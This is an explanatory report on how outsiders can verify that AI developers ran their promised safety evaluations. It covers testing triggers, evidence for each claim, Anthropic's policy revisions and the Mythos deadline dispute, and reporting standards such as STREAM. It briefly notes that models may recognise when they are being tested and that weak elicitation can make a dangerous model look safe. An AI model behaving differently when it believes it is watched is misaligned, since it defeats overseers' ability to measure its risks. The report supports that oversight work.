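# Independent verification of AI developers' scheduled safety evaluations

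## What does it mean to verify a scheduled safety evaluation?

Several companies that build advanced AI systems say they test them for dangerous abilities on a schedule, such as every few months or before each release. Independent verification means that people outside the company check whether the testing happened as reported, using evidence the company does not control. The idea is recent. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving outside auditors privileged, secured access to a developer's private information so they could assess whether its safety claims were accurate.

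Verifying a scheduled safety evaluation can mean checking whether the testing happened as the developer reported, or whether it was good enough to support the developer's conclusions. People often confuse the two, but a developer can honestly report a poor test or misreport the date of an excellent one.

The models in question are frontier models, those at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. An unchanged model can therefore drop out of the category as other models improve.

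A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, to help people judge whether it could cause serious harm. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the main techniques. Institute staff ask a model sets of questions and grade the answers automatically. They also give it longer tasks, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. They have specialists probe it at length, and they sometimes compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. All of these techniques depend on elicitation, which is the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability through better prompts, extra training, software tools and ways round the safeguards. Testers who put in little effort will tend to get reassuring results because they miss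 some of what the model can do.

### Why developers test more than once

Developers keep changing their models. During training they save copies, known as checkpoints, and a later checkpoint may have abilities that an earlier one lacked. The changes continue after release, often out of public view. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how developers retrain or compress the model, rewrite its standing instructions, replace its safety filters, connect it to new tools, and sometimes serve one version through a chatbot and another to programmers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used one model name continuously for nineteen months while changing the model behind it across ten documented releases.

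The AI Security Institute also counts some outside events as reasons to test again, including when another firm releases new software for running models as agents and when someone discovers a way around a safeguard.

A scheduled evaluation needs a trigger, and there are three kinds. The simplest is a calendar trigger, where a developer might promise to test for biological risk every three months. A compute trigger depends on growth in the computing used for training, so a developer might promise new tests each time it quadruples. An event trigger calls for a test when something specific happens, such as releasing a model or connecting it to web search. Some schemes combine these triggers. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised by the law firm Kennedys, developers run lighter tests at trigger points through a model's life and reassess their whole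 safety framework at least every twelve months.

The choice of trigger affects how easily outsiders can check whether a developer kept its promise to test. If tests are due on calendar dates, an outsider needs little more than the dates. If they depend on compute, she also needs the developer's training records to tell when a test was due. Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. Brundage and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning (a later kind of training) and the computing a model uses while answering have both grown in importance, and a count that covers only the initial training misses them. If an event triggers the test, people can dispute what counts as that event. Abraham and Bucknall found that current rules and codes use phrases such as "material change" and rarely tie them to a clear threshold, so a developer and a critic can disagree in good faith about whether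 a test was ever due.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation, roughly, as measuring the properties of a system or an organisation, and verification as determining whether a specific claim is true. They define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which may involve both evaluation and verification. A researcher who puts 500 biology questions to a model in June has evaluated the model. If she obtains the developer's logs and confirms that its staff asked a similar set of questions in March, she has verified a claim. If she also interviews the safety team, reads the minutes of the meeting that approved the release and compares it all with the company's published policy, she is conducting an audit.

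Rerunning a test is therefore a poor way to check whether a developer kept to its schedule, because it shows how the model behaves now, not what the developer did last quarter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should at minimum be able to query the model freely, but concedes that queries alone cannot establish whether a developer follows good practice. To establish that, an outsider needs access to the developer's documents and staff. Brundage and colleagues judge that most outside work to date has measured models rather than confirmed specific claims, partly because companies' claims have been too vague to confirm.

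### Who does the checking

A developer's own staff have the best access and the least credibility. A hired firm is an outsider, but the developer negotiates its contract and pays it. A party with independent standing, such as a regulator, or a journalist or charity that the developer did not engage, has no client to please, but without legal powers it usually has the least access.

Researchers use "third-party" in different ways. Cen and Alur reserve it for auditors whom the audited organization did not hire, and call a hired firm "external". *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses an older convention of first-, second- and third-party audits, in which a third party may be engaged specifically for the job, but it adds that a consultant paid by the company may not count as external oversight. Brundage and colleagues accept paid auditors as third parties if the fee does not depend on the result, but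 urge the field to find other ways of paying them. Readers told that a "third party" reviewed a test therefore still need to find out who chose and paid the reviewer.

Government testing bodies are close to independent. Nine countries and the European Union coordinate their work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. But even a tester that takes no money from a developer may depend on it for access. Developers mostly take part by choice, so an evaluator who embarrasses one may not get access to its next model.

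### Five checks on one claim

Take an invented claim: "We tested this model for biological risk every quarter." It breaks into five checks.

| Check | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did a test take place? | Logs of the model's answers; records of computing use; correspondence with any outside testers | The developer, and the outside testers if it used any |
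| When? | Time stamps on the logs, set beside approval emails and the release date | The developer; the release date is public |
| On which model version? | A fixed identifier for the checkpoint in the test log, and proof that the model in service matches it | The developer |
| With what method and result? | Questions, scoring rules, settings, tools, full transcripts, excluded cases | The developer or its outside testers; the public sees a summary |
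| Does the conclusion follow? | All of the above, with an account of how the model could contribute to harm and evidence that the test was demanding enough | Split between the developer, government bodies and subject experts |

At first, the developer controls nearly everything in the table. Much of the difficulty of verification is getting it out of the developer's sole control before anyone has a reason to alter it.

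Even the first check is difficult because it covers every test. An auditor who finds four test logs has confirmed that four tests took place, but not that there was no fifth with a worse result. This is an example of what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem, the general difficulty of establishing that nobody has left out anything material. One approach is to compare the computing use the developer declared with the use recorded in its machines' logs, and ask about any difference.

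Dates are easier to verify, but a quarterly promise still allows long gaps between tests. A developer could test on 31 March, 1 April and 30 September and still have covered three quarters. The auditor also needs the date of the release decision, because a test that finished after the decision cannot have informed it.

Abraham and Bucknall provide the most direct evidence on model versions. They scored nine developers that sell access to their models on what an outsider can see. Seven publish numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, and some of its scores for dangerous abilities were the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. None of the nine gives an outsider a way to confirm that the model it now serves is the one in its safety report. OpenAI's GPT-5 report, for instance, lists results under product-line names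 without identifying the dated version behind them. One person did the scoring, and it covers only public evidence, so developers may well hold the matching records internally. Outside confirmation is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a hash, a short code computed from the contents, and a tester who notes the code can later confirm that nothing has changed.

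*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives a useful minimum for recording an evaluation's method and result: the model version, date of access, sampling settings, surrounding tools, number of queries allowed and cases the tester excluded. Exclusions deserve particular suspicion because a developer can improve a score without falsifying any answers by discarding unfavorable runs as technical errors.

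Authentic records alone cannot show whether an evaluation's conclusion follows from its results. To judge risk from a model's score on biology questions, somebody must first work out how the model might help a person do harm. The AI Security Institute notes that this often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors, which state bodies are better placed to use.

### Passing four checks and failing the fifth

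Suppose the logs are genuine, the dates are right, the model version matches and the developer has disclosed its whole method. Each quarter its staff sent the model 520 requests for dangerous biological help, and the model refused them all. The developer concludes that its safeguards work.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, supplies the arithmetic for judging that conclusion. Compare a worse model, which gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000, with a better one, which does so for one in 2,000. The worse model would produce a clean sheet of 520 refusals about 59% of the time, and the better model about 77% of the time. The weight of the evidence is the ratio of those chances:

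$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

where $p_u$ is the worse model's harm rate, $p_s$ the better model's and $n$ the number of requests. Here the ratio is 0.77, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all. Somebody who began at even odds between the two would still put 44% on the worse model. By the same formula four clean quarters bring that down to 26%, but only if the staff wrote new requests each time and the model's harm rate stayed the same. Repeating the same 520 adds much less.

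The same test is good evidence about a more common failure. If the rates are one in 100 and one in 200, the ratio falls to about 0.07 and even odds become a 7% chance. The quarterly test therefore fails the fifth check because it has too few requests for such a rare harm, and inspecting the logs for authenticity would not reveal that. Kaur does not claim to know how rare dangerous biological answers are; the true rates are contested and largely unmeasured. The test could be improved with more requests, or with an attack that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones. Suppose an attack would succeed nine times in ten against an unsafe model and one time in ten against a safe one. A single failed attempt would then be as much evidence as roughly 4,400 fixed requests at the one-in-1,000 rate, though these success rates are illustrative and nobody has measured them for a real procedure.

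An evaluation can fail for reasons other than a small sample. The testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. The AI Security Institute admitted that its own methods fell far short of the most a determined user could achieve. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam's warning that evaluators are losing the ability to test models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

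### The case for outside verification, and for caution

The argument for bringing in outsiders rests on secrecy and incentives. Publishing a full biological test set, or an analysis of how an attacker might use the model, could help an attacker, so the public cannot check the evidence for itself. The developer also gains from a favourable result, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. An outsider bound to confidentiality can examine the secret material and publish only the findings, as financial auditors do. In some cases, government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. Many of the Brundage paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such reviews, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm a little. But the developers'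 own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, accepts much of the reasoning. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says outside assessment can help confirm safety claims, add independence and supplement expertise, in what it calls appropriate contexts.

One reason for caution is cost, which rises with the depth of the audit. If only some developers submit to audits, the careful ones pay for something the careless ones avoid. Access also creates risk: Cen and Alur cite trade secrets, security and personal privacy as reasons why companies limit what auditors see. False reassurance seems the most serious worry. Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor agreed to check. By early 2025, the AI Security Institute had said the science was too young for outsiders to certify any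 system as safe, and the companies and evaluators who spoke to NPR in 2026 still considered it far from sufficient to ensure that models behave as people intend. Readers of a press release can easily mistake a finding that four tests took place on the stated dates for a finding that the model is safe. These objections apply more strongly to some of the five checks than to others. Dates and version identifiers reveal very little, so the fear of leaks is a much weaker reason for withholding them than for withholding the test questions or the model itself.

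## What testing schedules have AI developers promised, and have they kept them?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for, when it tests for them, and what it does about the results. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counted eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Anthropic's case is the best documented, partly because the company keeps old versions of its policy online and has publicly admitted some lapses.

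Anthropic's known lapses are small, and several concern dates. The change in what it promises is much larger. In 2023 Anthropic promised to run tests at set intervals, but since February 2026 it has promised to publish reports at set intervals. Outsiders can check the new promise more easily, but they learn less from it about when tests were run.

### From scheduled tests to scheduled reports

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a developer that uses three times the computing and makes its algorithms three times as efficient has increased its effective compute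 ninefold. An outsider might be able to make a rough estimate of the computing, but only the company can measure its own efficiency gains.

Version 2.0, effective 15 October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but doubled the interval from three months to six, measured by the time spent accumulating improvements to a model after its main training run. Anthropic said the three-month interval had pushed teams to run comprehensive assessments often when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

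The same revision removed some numbers that an auditor could have used. The first policy had specified that staff should spend 1% of compute on elicitation, and that tests should leave a sixfold buffer between the current model and a dangerous one. Anthropic replaced these with promises to match the effort it would expect from a real adversary and to give informal estimates of how further scaling would change the results. It argued, probably correctly, that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. But the new promise about effort is harder to audit, because whether staff tried as hard as an adversary would is a matter of judgment, while an auditor could check the 1% figure against computing logs.

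Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, contains neither the compute trigger nor the testing interval. Anthropic instead promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it sets out its argument about how much risk its models pose and whether the benefits justify that risk. Each report must include the evaluations of every model it covers, with their results. The policy doesn't limit how old those evaluations may be, so Anthropic can publish a report on time that relies on tests its staff ran well before the period the report covers.

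Anthropic also changed the consequences of a bad result. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 contains no such general commitment. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations: when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Williams and Freund point out that the earlier commitment was never unconditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards.

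### What Anthropic still promises, and by when

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. These are its main dated promises, with what somebody outside the company could confirm about each.

| Promise | Deadline | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report on all publicly deployed models and on internal ones that pose significantly greater risks | Every three to six months | The publication date and the public models covered; only Anthropic knows which internal models it has |
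| Publish a separate analysis of a model "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed | When it publicly deploys the model | The date of the analysis; the policy defines neither "publicly deploy" nor "significantly" |
| Publish an analysis of an internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already analysed | Within 30 days of determining that this is so | Very little, because the clock starts with a private judgement |
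| Commission an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures | About once a year | Whatever Anthropic chooses to announce; it does not promise to publish the findings |
| Update its board on staff reports of non-compliance | Every quarter | Nothing |
| Publish any new version of the policy, with a list of changes | On or before the day it takes effect | The date and the full text |

The Risk Report is the closest thing to a schedule that remains, but it can leave a new model uncovered for months. Since July 2026, each report has described Anthropic's position on a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic published a report on 31 January with a coverage date of 1 January, and released a modest new model on 2 January, the next report could come as late as 31 July. The model could then be in use for almost seven months before any Risk Report covered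 it. If Anthropic released and withdrew a model between two coverage dates, both reports could omit it. Anthropic also publishes a system card (a document reporting a model's tests and safeguards) with new releases, and a much more capable model would need its own analysis at once, which makes the gap less serious.

The 30-day promise about internal models is the weakest in the table. The 30 days begin only once Anthropic determines that a model poses greater risks, and it has set no deadline for doing so. It could therefore put off the determination indefinitely without breaking the promise. The promise may still affect behaviour inside the company, but an auditor could enforce it only if she could see when staff had the relevant evidence.

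Anthropic does not explicitly allow anyone to waive a deadline, but its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Because the policy contains so many undefined words, the power to interpret a deadline may have nearly the same effect as the power to waive it. The officer and the chief executive also approve each Risk Report and propose changes to the policy. The board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself to account.

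Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving security and safeguards. Anthropic describes these as public goals against which it will grade its own progress. It says they are not hard commitments, so missing one would be embarrassing but not a breach.

### The round that finished three days late

Anthropic's web page of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) still includes a note from October 2024 listing how the company fell short during the policy's first year. The best-known shortfall is that its then most recent round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month interval ended. Anthropic said the extra time let its teams improve their elicitation and produced better evaluations.

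Anthropic made three other admissions. Staff had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy without first amending the policy, though it could be read as requiring an amendment. Tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some evaluations had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic judged that all four issues posed minimal risk.

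The missing elicitation techniques seem much more important than the three-day delay, because weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought that risk was low and said it had disclosed the limitation in an internal report. Outsiders could not have discovered the missing techniques from the testing dates alone.

Anthropic deserves credit for the note, since apparently nobody outside the company could have forced it to write one. But the note is weak evidence that these were the only problems, because Anthropic chose what to review, decided what counted as a shortfall and wrote the account. Anthropic responded in part by extending the interval to six months. This is consistent with its explanation that the old deadline led to rushed work, but equally consistent with wanting to avoid missed deadlines.

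Anthropic has also kept some promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

### Was a risk discussion of Claude Mythos due?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered to selected organisations for defensive security work but did not release to the public. A post called *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argued that the company had probably broken its own policy in the weeks before the announcement. The post relied almost entirely on documents Anthropic had published.

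Anthropic staff began using Mythos on 24 February 2026, the day Version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic published its analysis of the model's risks 42 days later, on 7 April, the day of the announcement. By then, many of the launch partners, which included Amazon Web Services, Apple and Microsoft, had been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic said that day that it had also given access to more than 40 other organisations.

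Two clauses of Version 3.0 might have required Anthropic to publish a discussion of risks sooner. The first required one when Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. The second required one within 30 days of Anthropic determining that an internal model could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

The dispute over the public deployment clause is about what counts as "public". Anthropic cited the clause in the Mythos system card when explaining its decisions under the policy, and described the model as significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. The author inferred that Anthropic regarded the April release as a public deployment. If giving the model to 40 selected organisations counts as public, then giving it to a dozen large companies several weeks earlier seems to count too.

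A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that a public deployment, in the ordinary sense, is one that members of the public can use. Mythos was never available to them, so the clause never applied. The passage in the system card might have been left over from an earlier document, or from a time when Anthropic planned a general release. The author accepted that this was a reasonable reading, but replied that it would leave the policy with rules for purely internal models and generally available ones, and none for a model released only to selected outsiders. The case for a breach looks somewhat stronger here because it rests on Anthropic's own account of the release, but it isn't conclusive, since a careless sentence in a system card can't settle what an undefined term means.

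It is harder to judge whether Anthropic complied with the 30-day clause. Anthropic had concluded that the risk from misalignment was "very low, but higher than for previous models". If "significant" refers to the increase over earlier models, a discussion was arguably due, especially as Anthropic had also written that the model could significantly affect its previous risk assessment. If it refers to the absolute level of risk, a very low risk arguably doesn't qualify. The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, which favoured the first reading, but the author thought its conclusion was too strong.

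Even if everyone agreed on the meaning, the dates would not show whether Anthropic published on time, because only Anthropic knows when, or whether, it made its determination. If it did so on 24 February, the discussion was due on 25 March. The April publication was on time only if Anthropic made the determination after 8 March.

Later versions of the policy removed some of the ambiguity. In Version 3.4, the internal clause applies when a model's risks "significantly exceed" those of every model Anthropic has publicly analysed, so "significantly" now clearly describes the increase. The clause also now covers only risks from misalignment and automated research, while the 2026 original covered chemical and biological weapons too. The policy still does not define "publicly deploy", so Anthropic could face the same dispute over its next limited release.

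Neither side claimed that Anthropic had failed to test Mythos or had hidden the results. The author thought the details mattered little for the largest risks, except as a sign of whether the company could write a checklist and follow it. That seems about right, but the details matter somewhat more for verification, because an auditor can't certify that a company met a deadline when people disagree about whether there was one.

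### Lapses that show from outside

Outsiders can detect a missed deadline without special access when a developer has publicly promised to publish something by a specific date. The two best-known cases from 2025 roughly fit this description, and in both anyone could see that a document was missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its flagship model, weeks before publishing a safety report on it. The first version of the report, published in April, was light on detail, according to Obsolete's May 2025 article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed its own deadline for publishing a finished safety framework.

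A late report means users didn't have it when the model was released, but it doesn't establish that the tests were late. Google may have finished its evaluations before the release and been slow to write them up, or it may have been testing while customers used the model. The public dates are consistent with both.

Outsiders usually cannot see lapses in the testing itself. Nobody outside Anthropic could have known that a round of testing ran three days over, because the company had not published each round's due date and completion date. To discover the missing elicitation techniques, outsiders would have needed the test settings as well as the dates. Journalists sometimes report what developers do not disclose. Obsolete recounts that the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had reduced the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. A shorter test may be a worse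 one, but the report does not by itself show that OpenAI missed a promised date.

The Mythos case falls between the two. Outsiders spotted the discrepancy by comparing the dates of internal use and publication, which were both public. But Anthropic had volunteered the date of first internal use, and it did not disclose the date of its determination. Publishing more dates gives critics more to check, so a company that wanted to avoid such arguments could disclose less.

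### How staff can report a breach

Some breaches can be revealed only from inside the company, so the public learns of them only if the developer admits them or an employee speaks up. Under Version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic keeps a channel through which staff can report possible breaches, anonymously or by name. They can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct what it finds, keep a record and protect the person who made the report from retaliation.

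AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, has examined the separate document that sets out Anthropic's reporting procedure. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. The channel seems to be open to research partners and evaluation organisations as well as staff, which would let an outside tester report a broken schedule. It covers only breaches of the scaling policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct and legal violations under policies that it had not published when AIWI wrote. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an updated version of the document with more ways to report, including an informal way for employees to ask whether something might be a violation before alleging one.

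Anthropic has to make very little of this public. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, whether or not the company substantiated them. If Anthropic finds that a report is true and involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, and it "may" then tell the public. It does not promise to publish even the number of complaints. If it publishes nothing for a year, outsiders can't tell whether nobody complained, investigators dismissed every complaint, or they upheld several and the company kept them private.

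Employees also need to know enough to recognise a breach. Until July 2026 Anthropic shared the complete Risk Report with all staff who held its regular clearance. It now promises the complete report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one to the rest. The company attributes the change to its rapid growth and the sensitivity of some of the material, which is a reasonable concern, but fewer people can now compare the full report with what they saw happen. Anthropic also undertakes not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, which gives them an alternative if they find the internal channel inadequate.

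### Should a developer be free to revise its schedule?

Developers defend revising their schedules partly by arguing that they are still learning how to test. Anthropic wrote its first schedule before it had run the tests for a year, and then found that quarterly rounds were crowding out better ones. If a company can never change a poor rule, its staff will put their effort into satisfying that rule. A company that fears being stuck with its promises may also make fewer of them.

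The old policy may also have discouraged honest measurement. Williams and Freund explain that reaching a higher danger threshold would have obliged Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. This gave the company a reason to conclude that its models had not reached the threshold, which could give a misleading picture of the risk. A report with no automatic penalty attached might be more candid. Anthropic also says that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to view it more positively, largely because they would rather a company be open about its limits than maintain promises it won't keep.

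Critics reply that a promise is of little use if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Obsolete cites Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define its fourth level of safeguards (ASL-4) by the time its models reached the third. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, its policy no longer contained that commitment in its original form. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, citing board approval and consultation with the Trust. The company later added that it had set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also included specific early-warning tests.

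Obsolete reported that the main version history did not mention Anthropic's decision to drop the promise, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. The list of changes in Version 3.4 clearly records the decision under the date of 31 March 2025.

The critics are right that if a company can extend a deadline it expects to miss, the deadline puts little pressure on it. But where the old texts survive, an auditor can apply the version that was in force on the day, so the critics' further claim that revision removes the standard for judging compliance is too strong. Anthropic changed the wording of the internal deployment clause on 2 April 2026, five days before it published the Mythos analysis, and the new wording might have excused the company. The post still applied Version 3.0, because a deadline running from 24 February would already have passed. Outside archives also help. ConductAtlas'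 *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026) holds a copy of Anthropic's admission about the three days, captured in July 2026, with a digital fingerprint of the text. It also records that Anthropic has since reissued the page under a new date, 14 August 2026.

Revising a schedule does more damage to comparisons over time. Nobody can work out whether Anthropic tests more or less punctually than in 2024, because it no longer promises to test at a set interval. It also doesn't have to give notice of a change, since it may publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect. A rule requiring, say, three months' warning before relaxing any deadline would still let the company learn from experience, but would stop it from changing a deadline it was about to miss.

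## What records does a safety test leave, and what can they show?

Most people who read about a safety test read the system card, which the developer writes last. By then its staff have usually made about nine other kinds of record, and the five checks depend mostly on those. Complete records would expose several forms of misreporting, including one that the leading reporting standard misses, but they cannot always show what a result means. In June 2026, for example, the evaluation organisation METR published three estimates of one model's ability from the same test runs, and the highest was more than twenty times the lowest.

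### From the test plan to the system card

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a novice rescue a failed laboratory procedure. Its staff write 50 questions and, before running any of them, a test plan that sets out what the test measures, how many times they will run it and what score would worry them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, goes further. It treats it as best practice for evaluators to approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before setting up the model. An early plan is useful to an auditor because its writers could not yet know which threshold would give a reassuring result.

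Next, the staff choose a checkpoint and record its identifier and which safeguards are active. They then try different prompts, settings and tools. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and how much the model may reason before it replies. The tools might include web search or a chemistry calculator. The International Network advises evaluators to record the settings they discarded as well as those they kept, and to tune on questions that don't count towards the final score. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final test. With 50 questions, that would leave only 10 to 15 for the final test, so this developer would do better to write extra questions for tuning.

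Running the test produces transcripts of all the model's inputs and outputs, including its tool use. A second model often grades the test and produces its own transcripts, and the grading code turns the second model's verdicts into a score. According to the same guide, evaluators should keep both sets of transcripts and the exact version of the code, and label each run as debugging, development or final. Some runs fail for technical reasons such as a server crash, so the staff also need a list of excluded runs with a reason for each.

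Someone then writes an internal memo on what the score implies, a senior person approves the release, and the developer publishes its system card. According to its contents list, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) devotes about eleven pages to each of three areas of the models' capabilities (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement) and roughly one page to each of two evaluations by the AI Security Institute.

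Access varies from one company and contract to another, so the middle column here is only a rough guide.

| Record | Who normally sees it | What it can help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Staff; sometimes a reviewer | Whether the developer moved its threshold after seeing the score |
| Checkpoint identifier | Staff; outsiders often get only a product name | Which version the result belongs to |
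| Prompts and settings | Staff; the public gets an outline | How hard the testers tried |
| Tools given to the model | Staff; the public gets an outline | Whether the test resembled real use |
| Full transcripts | Staff; outside testers have those from their own tests | Whether the answers support the score |
| Grading code | Staff; everyone, if the test is a public one | Whether someone else would get the same score |
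| Excluded runs | Staff | Whether the developer dropped bad results |
| Internal memo | Staff | Whether the system card softened the findings |
| Sign-off | Staff; sometimes the board | Whether the results arrived before the decision |
| System card | Everyone | What the developer is prepared to claim |

Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings. An auditor can check for softening only by comparing the memo with the system card. She also needs some assurance that nobody has altered the memo since it was written, which tamper-evident records are meant to provide.

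### What reporting standards ask for

A system card condenses all this material, and researchers have tried to specify what it should keep. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria cover how a test relates to a realistic threat, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's ability, how the model and people performed on it, and how the developer interpreted the results.

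Each criterion has a minimum and a standard for full credit. On model versions, for example, a developer must at least say which versions it tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and what safeguards each had. If it didn't test the released version, it earns full credit by estimating how the tested versions differ from it in ability. A reader awards one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. A developer may leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then vouches for them in the report.

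Some of the criteria for interpreting results would help an auditor a good deal. The developer should say what result would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered that view in advance. It should also report any notable disagreement among staff and how long staff had to consider the results before release. The model answer for that last item has tests finishing by 23 December, two weeks in January for the evaluation team to discuss the results, and release on 25 January.

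None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers the date of the test or the date it was due, so a developer could satisfy them all without showing whether it had kept to a quarterly schedule. The criteria also apply only to the reporting, so a full account of a bad test can score perfectly. A company could also meet every criterion with invented results, even though McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests among their reasons for wanting a standard.

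The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It leaves out open-ended probing by specialists and trials that compare people with and without the model's help. No second version seems to have appeared, but other bodies have published related guidance. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, announced a draft in January 2026 on how to choose, run and report automated tests on any subject. The International Network's July guide builds on that draft and covers the records behind a report in much more detail, including the labels that connect one run to another. Developers face no penalty for ignoring either document.

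### How complete are the published reports?

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, and then all three authors settled the differences. The companies had a chance to object. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and none met the other seven even partly. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete description of the evidence that would have overturned its conclusions.

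Individual tests did worse than that total suggests. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. The omissions could change how a reader saw the risk. For example, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

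Their sample was tiny, and they chose it from the more detailed reports then available. All three companies had written their reports before STREAM existed, so the scores are a starting point and provide little evidence of how developers report today. The three authors had also helped write STREAM, which may have made them more likely to think its criteria were right.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rates the leading companies more favourably. It describes an automated system that searched the public documentation of 50 models and used language models to score its completeness, for less than $3 in total. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest gaps included deceptive behaviour, hallucination and child safety. Anthropic's 80% is largely compatible with its 11 out of 23 criteria, because the Atlas scored coverage of a broad range of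 subjects, whereas Reed and colleagues asked whether a specialist could scrutinise a particular test.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey, which gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. It covers benchmarks of every kind, so safety tests are a small part. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and score type, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The temperature was missing for 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none.

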